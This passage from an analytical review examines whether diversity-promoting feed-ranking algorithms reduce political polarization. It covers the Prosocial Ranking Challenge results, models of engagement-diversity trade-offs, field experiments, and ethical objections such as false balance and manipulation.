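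Stray and colleagues report no correction for testing so many outcomes. If none of the rankers had an effect, ten independent tests would have a 40% chance of producing at least one result below the 5% threshold. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.5%. The pooled polarization result has a P value of about 2%, so it would no longer be statistically significant. This correction may be too strict here, because the researchers designed four of the five rankers specifically to reduce polarization. But the result is clearly weaker evidence than it would be if affective polarization had been the only primary outcome.

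The individual rankers have the same problem. Correcting for five comparisons lowers the significance threshold to 1%. The p-value for "Add News" is almost exactly 1%, and the p-value for "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" is slightly higher.

Stray and colleagues are somewhat encouraged that all five estimates point toward less polarization, but the estimates are not independent because they all use the same control group. If people in that group happened to become a little more hostile for unrelated reasons, every ranker would appear to have reduced polarization. The design of Piccardi and colleagues was stronger in this respect, although their sample was much smaller.

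The result also depends partly on X. Among people who hadn't used X in the two weeks before the experiment, the pooled effect was only −0.015 and not significant. Excluding only those who used X for more than five minutes a week left the estimate at −0.027, so heavy users of X weren't responsible for it. The smaller effect among non-users could be due to chance, but the experiment doesn't provide good evidence that the rankers would work on Facebook and Reddit alone.

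### Who stayed, and how much of their feed changed

The researchers screened more than 250,000 people to find their participants. Of the 17,095 who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for a week, 5,700 answered the survey just before the election, and 3,739 answered the last survey in January, for which the team had hoped to get up to 12,000 responses. People in the treatment and control groups dropped out at almost the same rate, so attrition probably didn't create the effect. But the results come from people who were willing to keep a researcher's software on their computers for months, and 62% of the sample were Democrats or leaned Democratic.

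The experiment lasted about six months, but most participants had had altered feeds for only three to four months when the final survey took place. The two tone rankers started on 6 September. The other three started a month later and didn't reach Facebook until 21 October, about a week before the pre-election survey opened. The main estimate averages the two surveys, so it doesn't show whether the effect grew or faded.

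The extension worked only on desktop computers, where participants spent an average of about 8.5 minutes a day on the three sites. Half of them said they spent more than 90 minutes a day on all social media, so most of what this group saw must have been on phones or other platforms, outside the researchers' control. If more exposure to a better feed has a larger effect, a change that also covered phones would have a larger effect than the experiment did. The size of the difference is unknown because the experiment didn't vary the share of people's social media use that it altered.

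### Diverse news did as well as better tone

The results don't settle whether tone or political side matters more, because one of the two rankers with significant effects used tone and the other used political side. Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic changed the tone of feeds without adding any posts. Add News, the closest of the five to the original diversity proposal, took a quarter of its posts from left-leaning outlets, half from moderate ones and a quarter from right-leaning ones. If these posts made up the full 15% of a Democrat's feed in those proportions, right-leaning outlets would supply just under 4% of the feed.

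This is close to the small budgets in earlier sections, and the effect is similar in size to the one Levy found. But something other than the opposing views may have caused it. All the outlets were rated highly reliable, half of the posts came from the middle of the spectrum, and every inserted post pushed something else further down. The ranker also picked articles that matched the topics in each person's feed, without checking that the person still received a balanced mix. Giving another group the same amount of like-minded news, or news about science and sport, would show whether diversity mattered.

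Unlike Levy's participants, the Add News group didn't find it easier to see things from the other party's point of view. Its estimated empathy was slightly lower than the control group's, and so was its knowledge of recent news, though neither difference was significant. If Add News did reduce polarization, it probably didn't do so by teaching people why their opponents think as they do.

Diverse Approval, the most direct test of cross-party approval, had the smallest estimated effect. This is weak evidence against selecting posts by cross-party approval, because the ranker used a language model's predictions of what Republicans and Democrats would value, and the researchers hadn't systematically checked those predictions against real ratings. Community Notes, by contrast, uses ratings from its contributors.

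The differences between the rankers may also be due to chance. Add News beat Diverse Approval by 0.033 standard deviations, but by a rough calculation the margin of error for that comparison is about 0.04. The gap between the two tone rankers is even smaller, and Stray and colleagues couldn't distinguish them statistically. So the results don't show that pushing hostile posts down matters more than pulling kind ones up, though that would make sense.

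A better test would vary party and tone separately. Researchers could randomly assign Democrats to one of four groups, which would see extra civil posts by Republicans, hostile posts by Republicans, civil posts by Democrats, or hostile posts by Democrats. The tone hypothesis predicts that civil posts will reduce polarization more than hostile ones, whichever party they come from. The diversity hypothesis predicts that Republican posts will reduce it more than Democratic ones, at least when the posts are civil. None of the experiments above can separate the predictions this way.

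### How the effects compare with other remedies

*Why Depolarization is Hard* (Holliday, Lelkes and Westwood, 2025) combined the results of 77 treatments from 25 published studies. The treatments included correcting false beliefs about the other party, encouraging conversations with opponents and showing people calls for civility from party leaders. On average, the treatments improved feelings toward the other party by 5.4 points on a 101-point scale.

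The 5.4 points are three and a half times the 1.5 degrees in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, and the true ratio is probably higher. The 5.4 points cover only feelings about the other party, while the 1.5 degrees also include people's cooler feelings toward their own. If half of the narrowing between the two came from warmer feelings toward the other party, the comparable figure is about 0.7 degrees. Piccardi and colleagues' 2.1 degrees are directly comparable to the 5.4 points.

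However, the larger effects don't last. According to Dartmouth's *Research Shows There Are No Easy Fixes to Political Hatred* (2025), three quarters of the improvement was gone after one week and almost all of it after two. The average treatment's effect would therefore fall from 5.4 points to about 1.4 after a week. Most of the treatments were single sessions, but a ranking algorithm can run every day for everyone on the platform.

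Stray and colleagues conclude that their effect is sustainable. Their data support this only while the altered ranking stays on, because participants took the last survey with the extension still running. Piccardi and colleagues measured participants' feelings one day after their intervention ended. Neither team tested whether people were still less hostile a month after getting their ordinary feed back.

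Holliday and colleagues also ran two new experiments. One gave about 3,500 people several treatments in one sitting, and the other gave more than 5,000 people repeated "booster shots" over time. Neither approach produced substantially larger or more durable effects. An altered feed resembles a long series of small boosters, so there is little reason to expect its effect to keep growing.

Holliday and colleagues argue that lasting change will require different behaviour from political leaders and different incentives for those who profit from conflict. Stray and colleagues reply that ranking algorithms are among those incentives, because they influence what politicians and journalists choose to post. Their experiment couldn't measure this influence, since it changed what a few thousand people read but left the rewards for people who post almost unchanged.

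## What diversity costs in engagement

A platform funded by advertising loses money if a new ranking rule makes people use it less. The fourth premise of the case for diverse feeds is that any loss to users and platforms is tolerable. In theory, adding a small share of opposing posts has little effect on engagement unless those posts drive people away. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge changed time spent on each platform by less than half a minute a day, but participants reported slightly worse experiences.

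### Four measures of the cost

"Engagement" can refer to several things that don't always rise and fall together. Time spent is how long people stay on the platform. Actions are clicks, likes, replies and reposts. Stated satisfaction is how satisfied people say they are with their feed. Retention is whether people still use the platform months or years later.

A company that tests posts for a week and counts only time and actions may choose posts that eventually drive users away. Suppose a platform shows Ann, a Democrat, a post that mocks gun control. She spends ten minutes on an angry reply and comes back twice to see who has answered, so her time and actions go up. But she would say it was a bad evening, and after a few months of such evenings she deletes the app. Ben, another Democrat, reads a thoughtful post by a gun owner and puts the phone down to think. His time and actions go down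 a little, but he is satisfied and uses the platform for years.

People can use a platform heavily while wishing it didn't exist. Risco and Lleonart-Anguix (2024), in *Feed for Good?*, cite research by Bursztyn and colleagues in which TikTok and Instagram users would have paid to have everyone, including themselves, deactivate their accounts.

### A minimum of every type of post

In *Optimal Engagement-Diversity Tradeoffs in Social Media*, Baumann, Halpern and colleagues (2024) ask how much engagement, measured by retweets, a platform must give up to guarantee that every user sees some of every type of post. As in the model by Vendeville and colleagues, posts spread when people repost them, but here all posts start with the platform, not with users. In each round, the platform can show each user one post, or fractions of several posts that add up to one.

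User i retweets a post of type t with probability pₜ(i). In the long run, the number of type-t posts that the user sees per round is

xₜ(i) = bₜ(i) + Σ pₜ(j) · xₜ(j) / F(i)

Here bₜ(i) is the amount the platform shows the user directly, the sum runs over the accounts j that the user follows, and F(i) is the number of those accounts. The formula divides by F(i) because someone who follows a thousand accounts misses most of their posts.

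Engagement is the expected number of retweets, Σ pₜ(i) · xₜ(i), added up over all users and types. Diversity is the smallest xₜ(i) anywhere on the platform. A policy has δ-diversity (δ is the Greek letter delta) if every user sees at least δ posts of every type per round. This is a demanding standard, since one user who never sees one type reduces the whole platform's diversity to zero. The cost is the fraction of engagement that the platform loses by meeting it:

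cost(δ) = 1 − (highest engagement with δ-diversity) / (highest engagement without it)

Without the diversity requirement, the platform maximizes engagement by showing each user only the type of post that would eventually set off the most retweets across the network. To meet the requirement, it can give a share δ of each round's post to each of the other T − 1 types and the rest to the best type. This reduces engagement by at most a fraction (T − 1)δ of the maximum. With two political sides and a δ of 0.02, the loss is at most 2%, even if nobody retweets the other side. With five parties, as in the French data, the limit is 8%.

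The cost is often lower because people sometimes retweet other types too. If each user's retweet probability averages at least α across the types and never exceeds β, then

cost(δ) ≤ Tδ(1 − α/β)

The proof relies on reposts already bringing users some content of each type, so the platform only has to add the rest. Baumann and colleagues also construct cases in which the loss in engagement equals the lower of the two limits, so no better guarantee is possible from α and β alone.

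### A small frontier

An example with invented numbers shows how the loss of engagement depends on whom people follow. Suppose there are two types of posts, those by Democrats and those by Republicans, and people are in pairs that follow only each other. Everyone retweets 10% of the posts they see from their own side. The table shows the share of engagement the platform loses at three levels of δ.

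| Minimum δ | Same-party pairs who never retweet opponents | Same-party pairs who retweet 4% of opponents' posts | Mixed pairs who retweet 4% of opponents' posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 10% | 6% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 25% | 15% | 10% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 30% | 26% |

In the middle column, α is 0.07 and β is 0.10, so the second limit is 2δ × 0.3, or 0.6δ, and the actual loss of engagement equals that limit. In the mixed pairs, a δ of 0.10 causes no loss, because a Democrat's Republican partner already retweets enough of the Republican posts they see (a tenth). Diversity therefore reduces engagement least for people who already follow someone on the other side, and most for people in echo chambers, whom the policy is meant to help.

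### The frontier on Twitter

Baumann and colleagues computed the same kind of frontier for two groups of Twitter users from June and July 2016: 7,284 who had tweeted about abortion after a Supreme Court ruling, and 3,975 who had tweeted about gun control during a debate over reform. They estimated retweet probabilities by comparing how many posts of each type a user retweeted with how many the accounts that user followed had posted. The table gives approximate values of δ for two levels of sacrifice, along with the first theoretical limit, (T−1)δ.

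| Engagement given up | δ, abortion (4 types) | Theoretical limit | δ, gun control (5 types) | Theoretical limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.03 | 9% | 0.025 | 10% |
| 10% | 0.07 | 21% | 0.04 | 16% |

The actual loss of engagement was about half to two thirds of the limit. The trade-off improved when the researchers assumed that people retweeted more, and giving up 5% of engagement in the abortion data then produced a δ of at least 0.06.

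But these figures don't show how much engagement a feed would lose by including opposing views. The researchers defined types by grouping hashtags that often appeared in the same tweets, and people on both sides of an argument use each other's hashtags. One abortion type included both #prolife and #prochoice, and another included both #gop and #hillary. A user's feed could therefore meet the diversity requirement without any posts in favour of abortion rights. The French data showed that people seldom retweet opponents, so a frontier calculated with political sides as the types would probably be closer to the theoretical limit, though even that limit is low for small values of δ.

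### A minimum that depends on what others see

A fixed minimum for every type also requires someone to decide which types count. If knitting were a type, the platform would have to show everyone knitting patterns. *Disincentivizing Polarization in Social Networks* (Borgs, Chayes and colleagues, 2023) proposes a minimum that adjusts to what people on the platform see. Each user's chance of seeing a type must be at least γ (gamma) times the average chance across all users. If 40% of the posts shown on the platform are Republican and γ is 0.5, at least 20% of the posts in every feed must be Republican. If nobody sees knitting posts, the minimum for knitting is zero. The platform can personalize freely when γ is 0 and must show everyone the same mix when γ is 1.

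Borgs and colleagues first considered a simpler rule, which limits how far any user's mix may be from the average. Under this rule, only the minority has to see posts from the other side. Suppose 60% of users are Democrats, 40% are Republicans, and all of them engage only with their own side. If no user's mix may differ from the average by more than 30 percentage points, the most profitable policy shows Democrats only Democratic posts and gives Republicans a feed that is half Democratic. The average feed is then 80% Democratic, and the Republicans' feeds are exactly 30 points from that average.

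The γ rule spreads the burden more evenly. The next table shows its effect on the same platform, assuming the platform picks the most profitable mix the rule allows. The formula from Borgs and colleagues covers γ up to 0.5, so the bottom two rows extend their calculation.

| γ | Opposing posts in a Democrat's feed | Opposing posts in a Republican's feed | Engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 100 |
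| 0.25 | 10% | 15% | 88 |
| 0.5 | 20% | 30% | 76 |
| 0.75 | 30% | 45% | 64 |
| 0.9 | 0% | 100% | 60 |

The last row shows that a very strict rule can eliminate diversity. Once γ passes about 0.83, the platform earns more by dropping all Republican posts. The rule allows this because it protects only content that somebody sees. A regulator who wanted more diversity would do better to keep γ at 0.5 or below.

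Even at 0.5, members of a small minority see far more opposing posts than members of the majority. On a platform with 90% Democrats, a Democrat's feed would be 5% Republican and a Republican's feed would be 45% Democratic. Each party as a whole sees the same number of opposing posts, but the Democrats' total is spread across nine times as many people.

### What the learning guarantee covers

A real platform has to learn what each user likes while following the γ rule. Borgs and colleagues treat this as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which each choice earns a reward and also provides information for later choices. Their algorithm estimates how much each user engages with each category and adds a bonus for categories it has rarely tried, so that it doesn't drop them too early. It then picks the mix with the highest estimated total that satisfies the rule for every user.

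Regret is the total engagement the platform loses compared with the best rule-abiding policy that knows everyone's tastes from the start. For n users, k categories and T rounds (T was the number of types in the previous model), regret grows at most roughly in proportion to n√(kT). The guaranteed limit on the average loss per recommendation therefore shrinks over time, falling to about a tenth after a hundred times as many rounds. With two categories and γ of 0.5 or less, no algorithm can do much better in the worst case.

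Under this guarantee, obeying the rule won't stop the platform from learning, but it can still reduce engagement. In the example above, even a platform that knew everyone's tastes perfectly would lose 24% of its engagement at γ = 0.5.

Borgs and colleagues also analyse a tax that lets the platform break the rule if it pays in proportion to the shortfall. In one version, the regulator needs only records of what each user saw. If the tax is low, the platform may prefer to pay it and keep personalizing.

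To measure the loss of utility to users, the researchers took film ratings from 58 people in the MovieLens database and calculated the best recommendations under the tax. They describe the loss as minor. It was smallest when they divided people into thriller fans and horror fans, larger with thriller fans and romance fans, and largest with all 18 genres.

Film ratings probably understate how much engagement a feed would lose by showing more diverse content. Suppose a thriller fan gives thrillers an average of 4 stars and romances 3.5. Replacing half the thrillers with romances lowers the average rating from 4 to 3.75, a loss of only about 6%. But the 3.5 is probably too high, because people rate films they chose to watch. Someone who dislikes most romances may have seen only the two that friends recommended. Random posts from the other party aren't selected to suit a strong partisan in this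 way.

The rule also treats all categories alike. If 2% of the posts people see come from a racist group, a γ of 0.5 requires that such posts make up at least 1% of everyone's feed. Borgs and colleagues acknowledge that their rule doesn't distinguish between a minority that deserves a hearing and a group of trolls.

### Posts that make people leave

In both of these models, an unwelcome post loses the platform at most the engagement that one post would have received. On a real feed, it might also make the reader close the app. Suppose each reader sees 40 posts a day, and the platform replaces the 20th with an opposing post that gets no response. The platform loses engagement on one post in 40, or 2.5%. If one reader in ten also closes the app at that point and misses the remaining 20 posts, the platform loses an average of two more posts per reader, and the total loss triples to 7.5%.

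Risco and Lleonart-Anguix define engagement as the number of posts a person reads before leaving. After each post, the reader continues with a probability that depends on how enjoyable the session has been. If people post their honest views, which the model predicts they will, enjoyment after e posts is

αe − (1−β) × (average squared distance between the reader's view and the e posts)

Here α is the pleasure of reading a post and 1−β is the importance of agreement. Readers also want to learn the truth about something, such as how well a vaccine works. But this doesn't affect how long they scroll, so the platform ignores it.

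Each person starts with an estimate that contains some error, and similar people make similar errors. The platform has data on who resembles whom, but not on their estimates, and it fills each feed with the people most like the reader. On a very large platform, these people are nearly identical to the reader, so the reader learns almost nothing from them. If people's estimates are typically off by 3 points, reading 30 such people leaves the reader's error at about 3 points, while reading 30 people with unrelated errors would reduce it to about half a point.

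As an alternative, Risco and Lleonart-Anguix propose a "breaking-echo-chambers" algorithm, which keeps the feed the same except that the top post comes from the person least like the reader. Suppose the vaccine is 70% effective and the reader believes it is 73% effective. Someone with the opposite error believes it is 67%, and the average of the two beliefs is the correct 70%. They conclude that on a very large platform, the algorithm lets the reader learn the truth without reducing agreement. On smaller platforms the result is ambiguous, because there may be no one whose errors are opposite enough.

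The claim that adding diverse content doesn't reduce engagement rests on a mistake in how the paper calculates disagreement. The paper gives the reader's expected squared disagreement as σ² − c²/σ², where σ² is the variance of each person's error and c is the covariance between the two errors. Because c is squared, this formula gives zero for perfectly opposite errors (c = −σ²) as well as for identical ones, even though the reader and the opposite person are 6 points apart. The gap between two estimates equals the gap between their errors, so its variance is 2σ² − 2c. For perfectly opposite errors this is 4σ², the highest possible value. The paper uses this second formula for the platform's expectations, and it also applies to the reader, who doesn't know the truth either.

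With this correction, the opposing post does reduce engagement, and it does so most at the top of the feed, where a reader decides whether to go on after seeing nothing but disagreement. In tenth place, it would be one of ten posts the reader had seen. A platform could lose less engagement by moving the post down, but people who leave early would never see it. The benefit also applies mainly to factual questions, since opposite errors about abortion don't average out to a correct answer.

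Opposing posts might still increase engagement in practice, as Ann's ten-minute reply did. Risco and Lleonart-Anguix mention evidence that people interact most with posts that are either very close to their own views or very far from them. The same caveat applies to the trade-off that De Pasquale and colleagues simulated.

### What happened to use in field experiments

*The engagement-diversity connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) reports the experiment most often cited as evidence of a trade-off between engagement and diversity. One group of Spotify users got podcast recommendations based on their individual tastes, and the other got recommendations based on demographics. According to Baumann and colleagues, personalization significantly increased engagement and significantly reduced the diversity of the categories people listened to.

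This shows that personalization can increase engagement while reducing diversity, but not how much engagement a platform would lose by adding diverse content. The less personalized group got podcasts that were more varied but also less well matched to their tastes, so the effect of variety can't be isolated. Guess and colleagues' chronological feed, which reduced time on Facebook, is hard to interpret for the same reason. A platform could keep personalizing and still require more variety, for example by offering a true crime fan a history podcast about a famous trial. Holtz and colleagues recommend developing personalization that takes diversity into account.

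Nyhan and colleagues' demotion experiment suggests that the loss of engagement would be tolerable. The experiment removed a third of the like-minded posts from people's feeds, a far bigger change than a 2% budget would make, but people saw only 4.5% fewer posts in total.

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge measured use directly. Pooling its five rankers, Stray and colleagues report these changes in active time on desktop computers:

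| Platform | Change per day | In seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | −0.37 minutes | −22 |
| Reddit | −0.20 minutes | −12 |
| X | +0.32 minutes | +19 |

If all three averages apply to the same people, total use fell by about 15 seconds a day, or 3% of the 8.5 minutes that participants spent on the three sites. Stray and colleagues conclude that the kind of content they tested doesn't necessarily conflict with the business model of social media. This is fair for X, where the increase in use was statistically significant at the 1% level. But Facebook lost use and doesn't share in X's gains.

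It is unclear why time spent on X rose. X's own ranking may not have been maximizing time, because it favoured posts likely to provoke replies, which may not keep most people reading. Some of the inserted or promoted posts may also have taken longer to read. On Facebook, people bored with the altered feed could have switched to the ordinary one on their phones, in which case Facebook would have lost less time than the table suggests.

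Stray and colleagues suspect they measured lasting effects, because research suggests users adjust to platform changes over about three months, and most participants had used altered feeds for at least that long. This is some evidence about habits, but not about retention over several years. The similar dropout rates in the treatment and control groups are mildly reassuring, although uninstalling a researcher's extension is different from leaving Facebook.

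Participants spent more time on X, but across the five rankers they reported slightly fewer positive experiences on social media and more negative ones. A platform's verdict on the experiment would therefore depend on which of these it measured.

### Is discomfort a cost or the purpose?

Participants in a study by Milli and colleagues preferred the political tweets in the chronological list to the ones Twitter's algorithm picked. A platform may therefore be able to please its users more while giving up some engagement. Users' complaints about a diverse feed also don't prove that their old feed served them well.

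Ranking posts by stated preference made the same participants' feeds more one-sided, so including opposing posts lowered their satisfaction. Some of that drop was probably due to hostility rather than disagreement, because the new ranking also removed attacks on the reader's side.

A single question about satisfaction can't separate posts that only make a feed worse from posts that annoy people by challenging their views. Suppose three Democrats each say that a post by a Republican made their feed worse. One read an insult. Another read a dull article about a Senate race in a distant state. The third read a good argument that rent control reduces the supply of housing, and was annoyed to have no answer. Sunstein wanted people to have the third experience. A platform should try to avoid the first two, even if it is committed to diversity.

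*The Influence of the Vocal Few* found that opposing comments made Democrats angrier and less curious than they made Republicans. Someone who is uncomfortable but curious could read on and learn something, but anger without curiosity is much harder to defend as a benefit. The result also suggests that adding the same number of opposing posts to everyone's feed could be more unpleasant for one party than for the other.

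The Prosocial Ranking Challenge offers little evidence that the discomfort was useful. If participants had been uncomfortable because they were learning from opponents, they should have gained some empathy or political knowledge, but there was no measurable gain in either. But their well-being didn't suffer, so the discomfort seems to have been mild.

Researchers could learn more by asking people a week later whether they were glad to have seen particular posts, and by letting them choose whether to keep the new feed when the experiment ends. Someone who complains about opposing posts but chooses to keep them evidently thinks they are worth seeing. The unpaid subscriptions to opposing outlets in Levy's experiment suggest that some people want such posts.

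Others would switch the feed off, and for them the discomfort is a drawback. It could still be justified if the feed made them treat other people better. If a conservative becomes less hostile to Democrats, the people who benefit most may be Democratic neighbours and relatives, who see none of the inserted posts. But a platform that relies on this argument is asking some users to put up with a worse feed for the sake of others. It would need better evidence that the feed reduces hostility than a platform that offers the same feed as an option.

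## Applying a diversity rule to a whole platform

The fifth premise is that the benefits of diverse feeds persist when a platform applies the policy to everyone, and that the platform can legitimately do so. Field experiments can't settle whether the benefits persist at that scale, and legitimacy is a question of ethics and law.

### Effects that spread between users

The Meta experiment that demoted like-minded sources altered the feeds of about one in 20,000 of Facebook's active adult users in the US. Nearly all of their friends had ordinary feeds and presumably shared what they would have shared anyway.

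In the earlier two-party reposting example, giving one user 10% opposing posts lowers the own-side share of that user's feed to 75%, while giving everyone 10% opposing posts lowers it to 70%. If people prefer to repost their own side's posts, as French Twitter users did, the shares are about 80% and 78%, so experiments on scattered users would give a fairly good estimate of how a platform-wide policy changes exposure.

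Experiments that change only some users' feeds may give a worse estimate of how a diversity rule affects hostility. Suppose a calmer feed leads a Democrat to stop insulting Republicans in replies. In an experiment, the Republicans still have their ordinary feeds and go on insulting the Democrat. If the whole platform changed, some of them would soften too, and the Democrat would have even less reason to be hostile. A harmful effect could grow in the same way, since people angered by opposing posts will write angry posts themselves.

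Stray and colleagues expect their rankers to reduce polarization more if a platform adopts them, partly because of network effects. This is plausible, but their experiment couldn't test it.

### What authors learn to write

In *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, Clementson (2026) argues that debates about feeds focus too much on whether ranking changes readers. People who post also notice which messages spread and write more like them, which gradually changes the supply of posts. A three-month experiment could therefore find no effect on readers' beliefs even if years of ranking had made that supply much worse. The article is a commentary and presents no new data.

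Some evidence supports the learning it describes. Ceylan and Wood (2026), in *From likes to trusts*, review research showing that users quickly learn which posts earn likes, and that sharing attention-grabbing content, accurate or not, can become a habit. In their own studies, changing the feedback to reward trustworthy posts reduced misinformation without reducing engagement. These results concern accuracy, but users could presumably learn to be civil, or to write for the other party, in the same way.

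The Meta experiment altered too few feeds to give anyone a reason to change what they post. A senator with 100,000 American followers would have had about five with an altered feed. Even changing the whole platform might not be enough to change what the senator posts. Suppose the senator's insults get 10,000 likes each and explanations of policy get 2,000. If a new ranking rule halves the reach of insults, they still get 5,000 likes, more than the explanations. The senator would get more likes by switching to explanations only if the rule cut the reach of insults by more than four fifths.

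A diversity rule would change authors' incentives by guaranteeing Republicans some space in Democrats' feeds. If the platform fills that space with the posts that get the most replies, it will reward Republicans who are good at enraging Democrats. If it uses posts that Democrats rate as worth reading, Republicans who want a larger audience will have a reason to explain their views. The rule would also give authors a reason to misrepresent their politics. A Democratic activist could open a "Republican" account that mocks Republican leaders and have the platform distribute its posts as opposing views.

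To measure these effects, researchers would have to change the feeds of whole communities, for example by introducing a rule in some countries a year before others, and then compare what people write as well as what they think.

### A simulation of the Italian debate

Without such an experiment, researchers have to rely on simulation. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, the study of Italian Twitter by Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello, estimates how several interventions would change a national debate. For each month, it models how often each of roughly 7,400 to 9,400 very active users retweeted each of 75 to 90 politicians, parties and news outlets. The expected number of retweets is

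posts viewed × chance that a viewed post is from the account × chance that the user retweets it

If a user views 500 posts, 4% of them are from one senator, and the user retweets a tenth of those, the expected number of retweets is 2. The chance that a viewed post comes from a given account represents the ranking algorithm. It increases with how often the account posts and how much people with similar habits retweeted it in the previous month. The chance that the user retweets such a post represents the user's own behaviour and depends on how many of the account's posts the user retweeted in the previous month.

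For a chronological feed, the researchers removed the influence of similar people. Users then saw posts only from accounts they had retweeted in the previous month, in proportion to how often those accounts posted.

They also designed their own intervention, which halves two settings. The first controls how much an account gains by posting often. At a setting of 0.8, an account that posts 16 times as often as another gets about 9 times the exposure (16 to the power 0.8), and halving the setting to 0.4 reduces that to about 3 times. The second controls how strongly the algorithm favours the tastes of a user's closest matches. Halving it gives more weight to people less similar to the user.

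The table shows the average effects if every user gets the intervention. Attention diversity is the effective number of accounts a user retweets, divided by the number of accounts in the data. Someone who retweets four of 80 accounts equally often scores 4/80, or 0.05. Segregation is the network's modularity, which is high when the accounts form groups with few retweeters in common.

| Intervention | Retweets per user per month | Attention diversity | Segregation |
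|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological feed | −1.5 | +0.012 | −0.11 |
| Designed algorithm | +3.8 | +0.001 | −0.01 |
| Videos warning about manipulation | −1.6 | −0.001 | −0.001 |
| Prompts to consider accuracy | −0.3 | −0.0002 | about 0 |

With 80 accounts, the chronological feed's gain in diversity is equivalent to each user retweeting about one more account. Users averaged between 11 and 52 retweets a month, so the loss in engagement is about 3% to 13%. The designed algorithm raised engagement but achieved only about a tenth of the chronological feed's gains in diversity and segregation. This doesn't prove that a platform has to choose between engagement and those gains, because Pisani and colleagues halved the settings as an illustration and did not search for the best combination.

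The model follows the real debate fairly well from month to month. The correlation between simulated and actual values was 0.86 for engagement, 0.85 for attention diversity and 0.61 for segregation. The simulated users were nearly always too segregated and retweeted too few accounts, probably because they can only retweet accounts they retweeted the previous month. Attention diversity also varied about half as much between months in the simulation as in reality, so the gains in the table may be too low.

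But a good fit to ordinary months doesn't show that the model can predict the effects of changing the algorithm. Much of the chronological feed's benefit comes from how the researchers define that feed. Suppose a user retweeted a left-wing newspaper 30 times last month and a right-wing one once, and both post equally often. The simulated chronological feed shows the user equal numbers of posts from each. A real one would also include followed accounts that the user never retweets, and for most people these probably lean the same way as the accounts they do retweet. The model may also underestimate the loss of engagement, because the researchers assume that people view as many posts as before, whereas Facebook users spent less time on the platform when they had a chronological feed.

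The simulation also leaves out the two effects that experiments miss. It keeps the accounts' posting fixed, and one user's retweets don't alter what another user sees that month. It is useful because it adds up many individual responses and measures segregation in the resulting network, which field experiments on attitudes don't do. But it doesn't measure opinions or hostility. In the Facebook experiment, the chronological feed had no detectable effect on polarization. That result could be consistent with the simulation's if a less segregated debate doesn't make people like their opponents more.

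### Who decides what counts as an opposing view

The first objection in principle is that a platform can't balance political views without labelling the view each post expresses, and it would have to label millions of posts a day. On a platform with ten million political posts a day, a classifier that is right 95% of the time would mislabel half a million of them. The errors may also follow a pattern. A classifier that has learned to associate religion with Republicans could label a Black Baptist church's notices as conservative, which would make a Democrat's feed containing them look more balanced than it is.

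Some methods need no political labels, so a platform's staff don't have to decide whether a mayor's post about policing is left-wing. Pisani and colleagues measure segregation from who retweets whom, which also suits countries such as Italy, where many parties don't fit neatly on a left-right scale. A platform could use the same information to show people posts from accounts whose audiences differ from their own. But groups of accounts can form around any shared interest, so the added posts might differ in topic rather than politics, such as opera posts shown to football fans.

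A government that could pressure a platform might have its critics labeled as extremists, or its own supporters as neutral. Publishing the classifier and letting authors appeal their labels would make such interference easier to detect, though it would also help people who want to manipulate how they are labeled.

### Equal shares for unequal parties

Because Φ is highest when all parties have equal shares of a feed, the method by Vendeville and colleagues recommends the least-seen parties most. In France's 2017 presidential election, the Socialist candidate Benoît Hamon won about 6% of the first-round vote. With five parties, a perfectly diverse feed would give the Socialists 20% of the partisan posts, more than three times their share of the vote. A small racist party would be overrepresented in the same way if the platform counted it as one of the parties.

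No choice of target is politically neutral. If a platform instead set targets in proportion to votes, it would limit the reach of fringe parties but also protect established ones, since a new party has no votes and would get no space. The rule by Borgs and colleagues also favors whatever is already popular, because it ties each minimum to what people on the platform already see.

A platform can also balance the parties while showing little variety within each. Bengani and colleagues distinguish between the range of items each user sees and the range of producers who reach an audience. One can rise while the other falls. On Spotify, personalization made each user's podcast listening less varied but made listening across all users almost 6% more diverse, because different people got different shows. A diversity rule could have the opposite effect. If a platform met its quota by showing every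 Democrat the same three Republican senators, each feed would be more balanced, but thousands of less famous Republicans would be no easier to find.

### False balance

Giving both sides of a factual dispute equal space can mislead people. If half the posts in a feed say that measles vaccines cause autism, half say that they don't, and the two halves come from different parties, the feed has a perfect Φ. Readers could reasonably conclude that experts are divided.

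A platform could apply the rule only to questions of value, such as how much to tax the rich, and leave out false claims, but many posts combine the two. Someone who writes that immigrants commit most crimes and that the border should therefore close is making a false claim and expressing a legitimate preference. Alternatively, a platform can insert posts only from reliable sources, as the Add News ranker did. This seems sensible for news, but someone has to rate the sources. If one party's supporters mostly read outlets with low ratings, the inserted posts will represent views that few of them hold.

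### Conflict worth keeping

Another objection is that a platform shouldn't try to calm people down. The campaign for civil rights bitterly divided Americans in the 1960s, and a ranking system that favoured posts both sides could accept might have helped preserve racial segregation.

Stray and colleagues agree that disagreement and conflict are basic to democracy and not necessarily harmful. They see a problem when disagreement hardens into strong loyalty to one's own group and hostility toward the other, making it difficult to compromise or govern. They want algorithms to mediate impartially by correcting false impressions and improving relations between groups. On this view, a platform should leave people free to fight over abortion or taxes but help them do so without seeing each other as enemies.

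This is a better aim than agreement, and it fits Levy's results, in which people disliked their opponents slightly less without changing their minds. It is harder to put into practice. The tone formula in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge takes points off for moral outrage. If a nurse posted that patients are dying in hospital corridors and that the minister responsible should be ashamed, the formula would probably rank the post below a pleasant story about a hospital volunteer, although a democracy needs this kind of conflict. The formula penalizes both outrage at what someone has done and contempt for a whole group, and a ranker meant to preserve conflict would have to distinguish between them.

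The benefits are also disputed. Stray and colleagues acknowledge that some scholars find little evidence linking partisan hostility to political violence or support for undemocratic practices. If those scholars are right, there is less reason to accept losing some justified anger in exchange for warmer feelings between parties.

### Manipulation and consent

Some people will see any attempt by a company to change their political feelings as manipulation. The usual answer is that someone already curates every feed. Bengani and colleagues list several ways in which platforms diversify what they show. Spotify, for example, recommends some music to help listeners develop new tastes. Chronological order isn't neutral, since it gives the most space to whoever posts most often.

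A platform can't avoid influencing people, but that doesn't make every kind of influence equally acceptable. A shop has to put something at eye level, yet customers would object more if the owner arranged the shelves to change how they vote. Secrecy makes such influence worse because people can hardly object to something they don't know about. Most participants in the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues noticed no effect on their experience of X, so a platform could probably make a similar change without most users realizing.

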